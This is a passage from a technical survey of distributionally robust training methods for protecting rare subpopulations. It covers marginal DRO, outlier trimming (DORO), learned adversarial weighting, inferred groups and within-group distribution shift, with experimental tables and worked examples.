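
In simulations based on the noisy-majority example, Duchi and colleagues added irrelevant features and measured the loss on the worst 5% of inputs. With up to ten features, marginal DRO clearly beat the alternatives from about 500 examples onward. With 50 features, it did worse than joint DRO only at the smallest sample size and beat both alternatives beyond 1,000 examples. Its loss stayed within 1.2 times that of a model trained with knowledge of the two groups, at every subpopulation size tested. However, they chose $\kappa$ using 1,000 extra inputs with 100 labels each, which few users could obtain.

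The first of the paper's three real datasets contains pairs of words whose similarity 13 people had rated from 0 to 10. A model trained the ordinary way made nearly random predictions on the worst 5% or so of the test pairs. Joint DRO cut the error on those pairs by almost half, and marginal DRO cut it further. The tests compared predictions with the average rating, so disagreement between raters did not count against any model.

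For wine quality, they trained on 1,500 red wines and tested on white ones. White wines are not a subpopulation of red wines, so no guarantee applied. Marginal DRO still had a lower loss than both alternatives, on the white wines as a whole and on their hardest subsets. This held for $\kappa$ from 0.1 to 300, so it didn't depend on careful tuning.

Results on the COMPAS recidivism data were more mixed. For each of seven attributes, Duchi and colleagues split the test set into people with and without the attribute and recorded the higher of the two error rates. The table shows these rates, in percent, for four of the attributes. Joint DRO is the CVaR version, and the marginal DRO results use the better of the two settings they report.

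| Training method | Young | Black | Other race | Female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 44.6 | 37.7 | 37.9 | 37.5 |
| Joint DRO | 45.8 | 42.9 | 44.5 | 43.4 |
| Marginal DRO | 45.0 | 36.3 | 35.3 | 35.6 |

Marginal DRO lowered the error by one to three points for six of the seven attributes. The exception was the split between young and other defendants, which already had the highest error, so the worst error rate did not fall. The paper's text reports the largest improvement for this split, but its table shows slightly higher error. Joint DRO did much worse than ordinary training on most of the splits. The better of the two marginal DRO settings had the smaller smoothness constant, which made it closer to ordinary training.

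### Discarding the highest losses first

Smoothness is one defence against wrong labels. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, propose a more direct one, which is to discard the examples with the highest losses before looking for the worst subpopulation. They assume that a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training data comes from an arbitrary outlier distribution. For each batch of training examples, the CVaR version of their method works as follows:

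1. Compute the losses and sort them.
2. Discard the fraction $\epsilon$ with the highest losses.
3. Compute the CVaR of the remaining losses and take a gradient step to reduce it.

The discarded examples stay in the dataset and may count again once the model has changed. For the losses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ is 6.2. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the method discards the loss of 10, and the CVaR of the rest is 3.5.

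To show that outliers cause the robust methods' problems, Zhai and colleagues trained models on 5,049 COMPAS examples. The two robust methods, CVaR and a Pearson-ball method, were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated from one pass over the data to the next. The researchers then removed the 200 examples that an ordinary model fitted worst, retrained it, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. On the remaining data, the robust methods became stable and accurate. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made ordinary training slightly worse and the robust methods much worse.

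The flipped labels are good evidence of sensitivity to label noise. The removal is weaker evidence. It took out a fifth of the data because an ordinary model predicted it badly, and some of those people may simply have been hard to predict or have belonged to a group that the model neglected.

The main experiments also used CelebA and CivilComments, a set of online comments to classify as toxic or not. The table gives test accuracy in percent. The worst group is one of 4 on COMPAS and one of 16 on each of the other datasets.

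| Dataset | Average: ordinary | Average: CVaR | Average: DORO | Worst group: ordinary | Worst group: CVaR | Worst group: DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 69.3 | 68.5 | 69.4 | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| CelebA | 95.0 | 82.8 | 92.9 | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| CivilComments | 92.0 | 89.1 | 90.5 | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

On CelebA, DORO improved worst-group accuracy by about six points over CVaR and recovered most of the average accuracy that CVaR had lost. The Pearson-ball version raised worst-group accuracy only from 67.8% to 68.3%, and its average accuracy fell from 83.9% to 82.2%.

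### Choosing a model without group labels

These results still depend on group labels, because Zhai and colleagues trained without them but used them on the validation set to choose the settings and when to stop. When they chose the stopping point on CelebA by average validation accuracy, DORO's worst-group accuracy fell from 72.2% to 45.4%, about the same as ordinary training with the stopping point chosen the same way (45.8%). Choosing by the lowest CVaR or the lowest DORO risk was even worse, giving 39.8% and 41.3%.

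Duchi and Namkoong suggest two substitutes for group labels. One is to sort the data by target value, cut it into five equal parts, and choose the settings with the lowest loss on the worst part of the held-out data. The other is to collect a small sample from a subpopulation known to be harder than average and tune on that. Both worked well in their regression simulations, even when the true minority was quite different from the substitute. Sorting by the target is less informative in binary classification, where it can separate only the two classes.

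The minimum size is also hard to choose. Blond men, the smallest group in CelebA, make up 0.85% of the training data, but DORO worked best on CelebA with $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.25. With $\alpha$ that large, the guarantee covers only groups with at least a fifth of the data, so the gain for smaller groups is an experimental result that no bound supports.

### Trimming in survival models

*Survival models* predict the time until an event such as death. The Cox model, a common one, gives each patient a risk score and compares each patient who dies with those still alive at that time. One patient's weight therefore affects the loss of others, so a program cannot sort patients by loss and discard the worst. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (October 2026) replaces the sorting with two sets of weights. The first is chosen to lower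 the total loss and can move weight away from suspect patients, up to a limit set by $\epsilon$. The second is chosen to raise the loss by concentrating on a share $\alpha$ of what remains. If the loss is a plain sum over examples, the method reduces to the CVaR version of DORO.

In a simulation of 3,000 patients, 90% were in a majority group, 8% were in a minority group and 2% were outliers. Models were scored by the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order, and guessing scores 0.5. The standard Cox model scored about 0.55 on the worst group. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the new method scored about 0.70. With $\epsilon = 0$, its results fluctuated widely during training.

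Further experiments used two medical datasets, with the survival times of 2% to 5% of the training patients corrupted. On METABRIC, a study of breast tumours, linear models scored 0.50 on the worst group with standard training, 0.57 with a Pearson-ball method and 0.61 with the new method. On FLC, a study of blood proteins and survival, the scores were 0.62, 0.63 and 0.63, a difference well within the variation between runs. The average error of the predicted survival probabilities on FLC, measured by the integrated Brier score, also rose from 0.100 to 0.119. Unlike the DORO experiments, these used no group labels to choose the settings, only the loss on the worst 5% or 10% of the validation data.

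### Telling a rare group from bad data

Both trimming methods select examples to discard by how badly the model fits them, but the model also fits a neglected group badly. Suppose DORO discards 5% of the 1,000 cases on which classifier A makes 50 errors and B makes 60. This removes all of A's errors, so its measured risk is zero even though it misclassifies half of the minority. B still has ten errors and a CVaR of about 0.11 at $\alpha = 0.1$, so trimming strengthens the preference for A.

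Zhai and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this problem with the training data alone. Their argument compares two models. For example, suppose the first has a loss of 10 on 1% of the data and 0 on the rest, and the second has a loss of 0.5 everywhere. If the 1% is genuine, the first model has a CVaR of 1 at $\alpha = 0.1$, and the second is better. If the 1% is bad data, the first model's true CVaR is 0, and it is better. The training data are the same in both cases, so any rule for choosing between the models must choose the worse one in one of the cases.

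Their positive guarantee is correspondingly loose. It bounds the risk of every group of size at least $\alpha$ by the larger of two quantities: three times the DORO risk, and

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared loss. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 1$, this is about 3, which is no help for a loss that never exceeds 1.

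A modeller can at least keep $\epsilon$ well below the size of any group that matters. If a group makes up 10% of the data and $\epsilon$ is 1%, trimming can remove at most a tenth of the group. CelebA had no such margin, because each batch of 400 photographs held about 3.4 blond men on average, and DORO discarded two photographs per batch at $\epsilon = 0.005$ and four at $\epsilon = 0.01$. Worst-group accuracy still improved, so the method cannot have discarded this group consistently, but as $\epsilon$ grew, worst-group accuracy first rose and then fell.

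Trimming works best when bad data fit even worse than the rare group does. The survival simulation was favourable in this respect. Compared with the majority, the minority had the effect of one of the two patient characteristics on risk reversed, while the outliers had both effects reversed and twice as strong.

The inputs can also help distinguish a neglected group from random labelling errors. A randomly mislabelled example usually sits among similar examples that the model predicts well, while the members of a neglected group may resemble one another and have high losses together. Marginal DRO uses this difference, and repeated labels make it clearer. The difference disappears if the group looks like everyone else in the recorded inputs, or if the labelling errors cluster. For example, if a hospital always records one condition wrongly, similar patients will have high losses together,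 and someone would have to check the records to find out that they are not a neglected group.

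## Learned weighting functions and inferred groups

A modeller without group labels can still give similar examples similar weights. One way is to compute the weights with a learned function that is too limited to single out individual errors. Another is to estimate the groups from the data and then train as if the estimates were correct.

### Between constant weights and free weights

Suppose a model gives each example a score $f(x,y)$, and the adversary's weight is

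$$r_f(x,y) = \frac{e^{f(x,y)}}{\mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{f}\right]},$$

which is positive and averages to 1. The adversary chooses $f$ from a permitted class of functions to maximise the weighted loss minus a penalty for straying from the training distribution:

$$\max_f \; \mathbb{E}_p[r_f\, \ell] - \tau\, \mathbb{E}_p[r_f \log r_f].$$

The second expectation is the KL divergence, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $f$ must be constant, every weight is 1 and the objective is the ordinary risk. If $f$ may be any function of the input and the label, the best choice is $f = \ell/\tau$, which makes the weights proportional to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, as in free reweighting with the KL divergence.

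Classifiers A and B show why the useful cases lie in between. A makes 50 errors, all among the 100 minority examples, while B misclassifies 6% of the minority and 6% of the majority. The table gives each classifier's error rate under the adversary's weights at $\tau = 0.5$.

| What the score may depend on | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 6% |
| The group | 11.6% | 6% |
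| Anything, including the label | 28% | 32% |

B is ahead only in the middle row. Specifying the function in that row requires group labels, so when there are none, the hope is that a learned function will approximate it.

### A generative model as the adversary

Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use a generative model, which assigns a probability $q_\psi(x,y)$ to every possible example. Their method, P-DRO, solves

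$$\min_\theta \max_{\psi:\, \mathrm{KL}(q_\psi \| p) \le \kappa} \mathbb{E}_{q_\psi}\left[\ell(g_\theta(x), y)\right].$$

For text, the adversary is a small language model that reads the label as an extra first word. Training on sentences it had generated would be risky, because bad sentences would spoil the classifier. P-DRO therefore keeps to the real training examples and uses the generative model only for their weights:

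1. Fit the language model to the training data, and keep a frozen copy $q_0$ as a stand-in for the unknown $p$.
2. For each batch, weight every example by $q_\psi(x,y)/q_0(x,y)$ and take a gradient step on the classifier. At the start all the weights are 1.
3. In the same step, train the language model on the batch with each example weighted by $e^{\ell/\tau}$, divided by the average of this quantity over the last few batches.

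The third step trains the adversary to imitate free reweighting. The imitation is imperfect because a language model can hardly make one sentence more probable without doing the same for similar sentences. Michel and colleagues call part of the derivation a crude approximation, but they needed it because direct gradient ascent on the original objective always diverged on a toy problem with two groups.

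The main test of P-DRO is BiasedSST, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative. In it, 95% of the negative reviews and 5% of the positive ones have "so," added at the start, which makes the word a spurious sign of a negative review. Label and the presence or absence of "so," divide the reviews into four groups. Ordinary training reached 95% average accuracy but only 2% on the worst group. P-DRO raised accuracy on the worst group to 35%.

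When Michel and colleagues replaced the adversary with a smaller network that was a much worse language model (perplexity 227 instead of 50), worst-group accuracy did not fall and was 44%. The results with each adversary varied by five to nine points between runs, so the smaller one may not be better, but the method clearly doesn't depend on an accurate model of the data.

### Learning the ratio directly

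Good generative models with exact probabilities are slow or unavailable for many kinds of data, including images. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, therefore learn the ratio $q/p$ itself. In this version, RP-DRO, the adversary is a second network, usually of the same design as the classifier, that outputs the score $f_\psi(x,y)$. Averaging $e^{f}$ over the whole training set at every step would be too expensive, so RP-DRO normalises within each batch. If the $n$ examples in a batch have scores $f_1, \dots, f_n$, then

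$$w_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{e^{f_1} + \dots + e^{f_n}}, \qquad \text{objective} = \sum_i w_i \ell_i - \tau \sum_i w_i \log w_i.$$

At each step the classifier moves down the gradient of the weighted loss while the adversary moves up the gradient of the whole objective. The main setting to tune is $\tau$.

With a batch of one, the weight is always 1 and the method becomes ordinary training. Small batches are also a problem because many contain no examples from a rare group. On BiasedSST, worst-group accuracy was 38% with batches of 4 and 44% with batches of 64, compared with 33% for ordinary training in the same experiment.

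The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for the main experiments. The toxicity data are 100,000 tweets, grouped by label and by the dialect an automatic classifier assigned. Only Group DRO, which trains on the true groups, used group labels. The other methods did not use them even to choose settings.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Free, KL | P-DRO | RP-DRO | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
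| BiasedSST | 2.2 | 28.1 | 35.0 | 50.7 | 67.7 |
| Toxicity | 19.6 | 17.5 | 30.3 | 53.5 | 55.2 |
| Waterbirds | 68.3 | 72.2 | – | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| CelebA | 40.3 | 43.3 | – | 55.8 | 89.2 |

RP-DRO did very well on text, and on the tweets it almost matched training with known groups. The evidence on images is weaker. RP-DRO's lead over free reweighting on Waterbirds is smaller than the variation between runs, and on CelebA it closed less than a third of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO.

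### Does the adversary find groups or noise?

Michel and colleagues looked at which BiasedSST reviews got the highest weights early in training. Positive reviews that begin with "so," make up about 2.5% of the data. They made up 26% of the tenth of reviews that RP-DRO weighted most, but only 9% of the tenth with the highest losses. Since 26% of a tenth is 2.6% of the data, the top tenth by weight contained practically the whole rare group, while the top tenth by loss contained little more than a third of it.

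They also corrupted the training labels. With 10% noise, the average accuracy of the free reweighting methods fell from about 85% to 65%, while RP-DRO's fell by about 5 points. With 50% noise, no method did better than chance. This is good evidence that a learned function puts less weight on scattered label errors than free reweighting does, though the test used only one setting of each method and did not include ordinary training. It also used group labels to choose the best model from each run.

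It isn't obvious why the learned function works so well. An adversary as large as the classifier can in principle recognise every example the classifier gets wrong, so its best weights should be close to those of free reweighting. Michel and colleagues suggest that it never reaches those weights because the classifier keeps changing. In a toy problem, they let the adversary take up to 100 steps for each step of the classifier. Worst-group accuracy fell as the number of steps grew, and fell further for larger adversaries.

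So the restriction lies partly in the training schedule, and this weakens the theory. Nobody can write down the set of distributions that RP-DRO protects against. An adversary that stops short of the maximum also gives no upper bound on the risk, so a low weighted loss may only mean that the adversary learned too slowly to find the worst-case weights.

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, had already trained a classifier and a weighting model together, for cases where privacy or regulation keeps features such as race and sex out of the data. The weighting model uses the remaining features and the label, which they hypothesised would help to show where a model is unfair. On several datasets the method raised the worst-off protected group's AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random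 negative one. It can help a group only if the recorded data contain some information about who belongs to it, such as a postcode.

### Groups from clusters and from errors

Estimating the groups has the advantage of making the uncertainty set explicit again. GEORGE (2020) trains a network normally, clusters its internal representations within each class, and runs Group DRO on the clusters. Earlier work had done something similar with topics in text. "Just train twice" (JTT) trains one model, then trains again with more weight on the examples the first model got wrong. EIIL looks for the split of the data on which a first model's predictions are least consistent.

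*Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues, 2022) points out that a bad first stage spoils the second. If the first model in JTT has memorised the training data, it makes no errors, so the second stage has nothing to reweight. The user must therefore tune how long to train the first model.

Kim and colleagues apply the clustering approach to tabular foundation models such as TabPFN. TabPFN compares a new row with labelled training rows and distributes attention among them. The probability it gives to a class is the total attention on rows with that label. Their method, DR-TFM, changes only a small network that rescales this comparison, with 8,320 parameters or 0.016% of the model:

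1. Compute TabPFN's internal representation of every training row and cluster the rows within each class. A measure of how well the clusters separate chooses their number, and it chose two per class on every dataset.
2. Use 70% of the rows for comparison and the other 30% to compute the loss of each cluster.
3. Train the small network with Group DRO, including the adjustment for group size.
4. Keep the version with the highest accuracy on the worst cluster of a validation set.

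In their simulation with two rare groups, the share of a typical minority test row's attention that went to rows from its own group rose from 23% before this training to 56% afterwards.

On five tabular benchmarks, average worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 72.6%. Using the true groups instead of the clusters gave 73.7%, only about one point higher. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 48.0%, and fine-tuning with equal weight for each class reached 48.4%, so the gain doesn't seem to come just from balancing the labels. GEORGE, which trains a small network from scratch, reached 62.9%. Ordinary training of a similar network gave 44.7%, and three forms of free reweighting gave between 43% and 48%.

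Using eight clusters per class instead of two lowered DR-TFM's worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 61.4%, and GEORGE's from 63.8% to 44.5%. On US census data, the number of clusters made little difference to DR-TFM, but the method lowered worst-group accuracy from 71.9% to 66.4% when Kim and colleagues trained on Massachusetts and tested on Michigan. Training with the true groups avoided this drop, which suggests that the clusters did not match the groups in the test.

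### Partial and probabilistic labels

Sometimes a few people have stated their group and the rest have not. Lokhande and colleagues do not guess the missing labels, partly because a guess about someone's race or age may be wrong or may reveal what that person wanted to hide. Their Worst-off DRO protects against every assignment that fits what is known. Let $a_{ij}$ be the degree to which example $i$ belongs to group $j$. The objective is

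$$\min_\theta \max_{a} \max_j \frac{\sum_i a_{ij}\, \ell_i}{\sum_i a_{ij}}.$$

Each example's group memberships are non-negative and sum to 1, examples with known groups stay in them, and each group's total share must lie within $\epsilon$ of a given proportion $p_j$. If the true assignment meets these conditions, the objective is at least as high as the worst-group loss for the true groups. With two groups, $N$ examples and the correct proportions, the true assignment meets them with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-2N\epsilon^2}$, which is 98.7% for 1,000 examples and $\epsilon = 0.05$. However, this $\epsilon$ is generous, since it lets a 10% group shrink to 5%.

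With no group labels and $\epsilon = 0$, the adversary can fill the smallest group with the highest losses. The objective is then CVaR at the level of that group's share, so the adversary can again reweight cases freely. Each known label limits how the adversary can assign cases to groups. In the example with classifiers A and B, A's worst-case risk is 0.5 however many labels are known. B's is 0.6 when no labels are known, about 0.49 when a random fifth are, and 0.33 when half are. Labelling a fifth of the cases is therefore just enough to make B the better choice.

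Lokhande and colleagues report better minority-group performance on three image datasets and one tabular dataset, without a loss of overall accuracy. When they estimate the group proportions from the labelled examples, they assume the labels are missing at random. If members of the minority are more likely to withhold their group, the estimated share will be too low, and the true assignment may fall outside the set unless $\epsilon$ is large.

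### Environments from prototypes

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, divide the training data while the network is learning. After a short period of ordinary training, they average the network's representations of each class to get a *prototype*. For an example with representation $\phi(x)$ and label $y$, the margin is

$$s = \cos(\phi(x), \mu_y) - \cos(\phi(x), \mu_{y'}),$$

where $\mu_y$ is the prototype of its own class and $\mu_{y'}$ that of the other class. A waterbird on land should have a low margin if the network relies on backgrounds. ProME splits the data at the median margin into two "environments" of equal size. It then trains on the average of their two losses plus penalties, one of which is the variance of those losses. With two environments, the higher loss is exactly the average plus the square root of this variance.

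This controls the loss on the true groups only if they resemble the environments. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Wang and colleagues prove that if every true group is within total variation distance $\rho$ of some environment, the worst-group error rate is at most the worst environment's error rate plus $\rho$.

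They do not estimate $\rho$, but for Waterbirds it must be close to 1. Half of the training set is about 2,400 images, so even if all 56 waterbirds on land fell into the low-margin half, they would make up only 2.3% of it. $\rho$ would then be about 0.98, and the bound is almost uninformative at that value.

ProME finishes by retraining the network's last layer on validation data with known groups. It does this for several saved versions of the network and keeps the one with the best worst-group accuracy. This gave worst-group accuracies of 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. Published figures for retraining the last layer of an ordinary network are 92.9%, 88.3% and 70.1%.

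Most of this success probably comes from the last step, the retraining. Wang and colleagues compared four ways of handling the environments on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before retraining and from 90.3% to 91.6% after it, and the version without a penalty did slightly better than the standard one. On CivilComments, retraining narrowed the spread from ten points to 0.3. The large gain over earlier work on that dataset therefore needs another explanation, such as differences in training between the papers.

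### A cluster that mixes a rare group with wrong labels

Suppose 2% of the roughly 3,500 images of landbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset are mislabelled as waterbirds. Clustering the images labelled "waterbird" would probably group these 70 images with the 56 images of real waterbirds on land, because they share a background. A classifier that identifies every bird correctly would then have a measured error rate of 56% in this cluster and close to zero elsewhere.

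Group DRO will train the model to reduce the 56% error rate. If the model cannot distinguish the mislabelled landbirds from the others, it can do this only by classifying more landbirds on land as waterbirds. The two error rates become equal when it classifies 36% of them as waterbirds. Ordinary training does not push the model to do this, because the 70 wrong labels are only 1.5% of the data.

Better clustering makes the problem worse. If the 70 mislabelled birds form their own cluster, the error rates are equal only when the model misclassifies half of the landbirds on land. Knowing the backgrounds doesn't help, because the group "labelled waterbird, on land" contains the same 126 images. Subtracting the best achievable loss, the usual remedy for noisy groups, doesn't help either. Every image in the cluster has the same recorded label, so a model that always predicts "waterbird" has no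 measured errors there, and the amount to subtract is zero.

ProME's environments are so large that these 70 birds make up only about 3% of the low-margin half. They do little harm there, but the 56 real waterbirds on land gain little influence for the same reason. In RP-DRO, the adversary takes both the image and the label as input, so it could learn to give more weight to anything that looks like a landbird and is labeled "waterbird". The label-noise test doesn't cover this case, because its errors were spread over all the reviews.

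Like smooth weights over inputs, a weighting function that sees only the image would be safer, because it must treat the mislabelled landbirds like the thousands with correct labels. With clusters, a person can also inspect the cluster with the highest loss, and 126 images don't take long to check.

### Group labels used to choose the model

Many methods that train without group labels still use them on validation data. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, which Wang and colleagues collected from the original papers. XRM infers groups and passes them to Group DRO.

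| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 74.9 | 46.9 | 55.6 |
| XRM | none | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.2 |
| JTT | choosing the model | 86.7 | 81.1 | 69.3 |
| EIIL | choosing the model | 78.7 | 83.3 | 67.0 |
| ProME | fitting the last layer, choosing the model | 93.1 | 89.3 | 78.7 |
| Group DRO | training, choosing the model | 91.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 |

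The XRM results show that good worst-group accuracy is possible on these benchmarks without any group labels. But the papers use different training set-ups, so the table cannot show how much the validation labels help any one method.

The P-DRO experiments compare the same methods with and without group labels on the validation data. On the toxicity tweets, choosing the model by its validation accuracy on the worst group raised test accuracy on that group from 19.6% to 34.1% for ordinary training, from 17.5% to 43.1% for free reweighting and from 30.3% to 47.6% for P-DRO. Ordinary training with the labels was thus more accurate on the worst group than P-DRO without them. On a smaller set of tweets, however, using the labels lowered P-DRO's accuracy from 69.1% to 63.1%.

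To choose a model without group labels, P-DRO saves the adversaries produced during training and discards any whose KL divergence exceeds $\log 10$, the value for an adversary that puts all its weight on a tenth of the data. It then picks the model with the lowest validation loss against the worst remaining adversary. In one comparison on BiasedSST, this gave a worst-group validation accuracy of 32%, compared with 51% for choosing with group labels and 0% for choosing by average accuracy. RP-DRO does the same with the 0-1 loss, which makes sense only because its adversaries are limited. If the weights were unrestricted, this method would normally pick the model with the highest average accuracy.

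DR-TFM needs no true group labels at any stage, but it uses the same clustering rule for training and model selection. If the clusters miss the group that matters, the validation score will not reflect the failure, and the drop from 71.9% to 66.4% on Michigan could have gone unnoticed. Detecting a drop of that size takes a fair number of labels, since even with 400 labelled rows from the affected group, the standard error of the measured accuracy would be a little over two points.

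## When the groups themselves change

Group reweighting and Group DRO both assume that the distribution inside each group stays fixed. Suppose each hospital's patients form a group. If one hospital buys a new scanner, its images change even if its share of the patients does not. If doctors revise the definition of a disease, similar patients get different labels. A hospital that supplied no training data has no examples to reweight. In each case the test distribution can lie outside the set of mixtures of the training groups, and the worst-group risk is then no longer guaranteed to bound the test risk.

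A group can also keep its definition while its members change. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) examines a hospital readmission model trained at a well-resourced academic hospital and applied at a safety-net hospital. The model's performance fell sharply for patients with many emergency visits. Patients at the safety-net hospital use emergency departments for very different reasons, so the same record of visits describes a different kind of patient. Splitting the group by reason for visit might restore the subpopulation shift assumption, but only if the data include those reasons.

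### How much change the guarantee can absorb

If the groups change only a little, a weaker guarantee survives. Let $P_g$ be the distribution of group $g$ in training and $Q_g$ its distribution at test time. Suppose that losses lie between 0 and $M$, and that the total variation distance between $P_g$ and $Q_g$ is at most $\varepsilon$ for every group. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_g}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell] = \int \ell\,(q_g - p_g) \;\le\; M \int (q_g - p_g)_+ \;\le\; M\varepsilon.$$

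The first inequality drops the examples that have become rarer and assumes the maximum loss on those that have become more common. The integral that remains is the total variation distance. Averaging over any test proportions $\pi'_g$ gives

$$\sum_g \pi'_g\, \mathbb{E}_{Q_g}[\ell] \;\le\; \max_g R_g + M\varepsilon.$$

No smaller bound holds in general, because the change may take a share $\varepsilon$ of the worst group's examples that have zero loss and replace them with examples that have loss $M$.

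Group DRO's worst-group error rate on Waterbirds was 8.6%. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ the bound is 10.6%, which is still useful. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it is 18.6%, and above about $\varepsilon = 0.41$ it exceeds 50%, the error rate of tossing a coin. Cross-entropy has no maximum, so the modeller must impose one. If the model never gives a label a probability below 0.001, the maximum loss $M$ is 6.9, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ adds 0.69 to the bound. A model that always gives two labels equal probability also has a loss of 0.69 on every example, so the bound is no better than guessing even if the worst-group risk is zero.

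Total variation measures how much of the distribution has changed, not how far the examples have moved. If a new definition of a disease changes the labels of 10% of a group's patients, $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.1. But if a new scanner makes every image very slightly brighter than all the old ones, $\varepsilon$ is 1, even if a radiologist would not notice the difference. We also cannot determine $\varepsilon$ from the training data. The readmission rates at the two hospitals in the readmission study were 12.4% and 18.5%, so the total variation distance between their patient populations is at least 0.061, but it could be far larger.

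The added term also gives no reason to train a different model, since it is the same for every group. A similar problem arises if the adversary may reweight the examples inside each group within an f-divergence ball. Under the 0-1 loss, a deterministic classifier's worst-case risk in a group is then a function $\phi$ of its error rate there, and $\phi$ never decreases. If every group has the same radius,

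$$\max_g \phi(R_g) = \phi\big(\max_g R_g\big),$$

so the objective ranks classifiers as Group DRO does, apart from ties once the risk reaches 1. Free reweighting of all the data selects the same classifier as ordinary training, and free reweighting inside groups selects the same one as Group DRO. To change the model, an extension needs different radii for different groups or a set that takes account of where the examples lie.

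### Which shifts occur in practice

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied shifts between places and years in five tabular datasets from the US Census and traffic records. For each pair of training and test settings, they measured how much of the drop in accuracy came from changes in the inputs and how much from changes in $P(Y \mid X)$.

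The split needs a distribution $S$ of inputs that are common in both settings. Let $m_P(x)$ and $m_Q(x)$ be the model's conditional risk at input $x$ in the training and test settings. The rise in risk is then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[m_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[m_P]}_{\text{inputs}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[m_Q - m_P]}_{P(Y \mid X)} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[m_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[m_Q]}_{\text{inputs}}.$$

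The middle term compares the two settings on the same inputs, so only a change in how labels depend on inputs can affect it.

In 169 pairs, accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. For 87% of these pairs, the change in $P(Y \mid X)$ accounted for more than half of the fall. The table shows seven examples that Liu and colleagues chose to cover a wide range.

| Task and shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to $P(Y \mid X)$ |
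|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% |

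Liu and colleagues created the last shift in the table artificially, by changing the shares of two age groups in California from 80% and 20% to 20% and 80%. It is the only shift in the table where just the proportions of known groups change. They had to construct it because changes in $P(Y \mid X)$ dominated the natural shifts.

Later work supports this, though not all of it is independent. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* analysed 7,650 pairs and also found that changes in $P(Y \mid X)$ were more prevalent in tabular data, but its three datasets come from the same census source. In healthcare, *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes combined shifts, such as changes in both the inputs and $P(Y \mid X)$, as more common than not. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) found that two leading tabular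 methods were less accurate under concept shift than under covariate shift. This evidence is weaker because the two kinds of shift came from different datasets, which may differ in difficulty regardless of the shift.

Liu and colleagues argue that $P(Y \mid X)$ should change less for images and text than for tabular data, unless the labels are very noisy, because the pixels or words usually contain most of what is needed to determine the label. A table of census answers, by contrast, leaves out much of what determines a person's income.

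*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ is not well defined when the two settings have different inputs, since there is nothing to compare. The shared distribution avoids this problem by including only inputs found in both settings, so the split's middle term doesn't cover people in Puerto Rico who resemble nobody in California.

### Hidden groups behind a changed relationship

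$P(Y \mid X)$ can change without violating the subpopulation assumption. In the two-clinic example, changing the clinics' shares was enough to change it. Label shift can also change it, because when a disease becomes more common, patients with a given symptom are more likely to have that disease. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* links the loss of accuracy under shift to changes in the label distribution, which suggests that some of the benchmark's shifts are partly changes in class proportions.

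The modeller's groups cannot produce the change if the probability of a label at a given input is nearly the same in every group.

Demographic groups often seem to have this weakness. On five common tabular benchmarks, Liu and colleagues trained a model on the largest demographic group (white men, for example) and tested it on the smallest (non-white women). They measured its *relative regret*, the percentage by which its error rate on the test group exceeds that of the best model for that group. The regret was small on all five benchmarks, so the best predictions must be similar across the groups. Reweighting these groups is therefore unlikely to prepare a model for a shift like the one from California to Puerto Rico.

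When Liu and colleagues added a census variable on how well people speak English, the income model's accuracy in Puerto Rico rose from 71.4% to 79.7%, and the gap to California shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Most of the apparent change in $P(Y \mid X)$ was thus a change in the mix of people with different levels of English. The subpopulation assumption was roughly right for this shift, but the model lacked the variable that defined the subpopulations.

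Finding such a variable takes knowledge of the new setting. Liu and colleagues fit one model to each setting, then use a shallow decision tree to find the inputs on which the two models disagree most. For the income task, these were mostly college-educated people in business and education jobs. An analyst can then look for relevant information about these people that is missing from the table, or collect more data on them. This method needs some labelled examples from the new setting, whereas worst-case training is meant to work without them.

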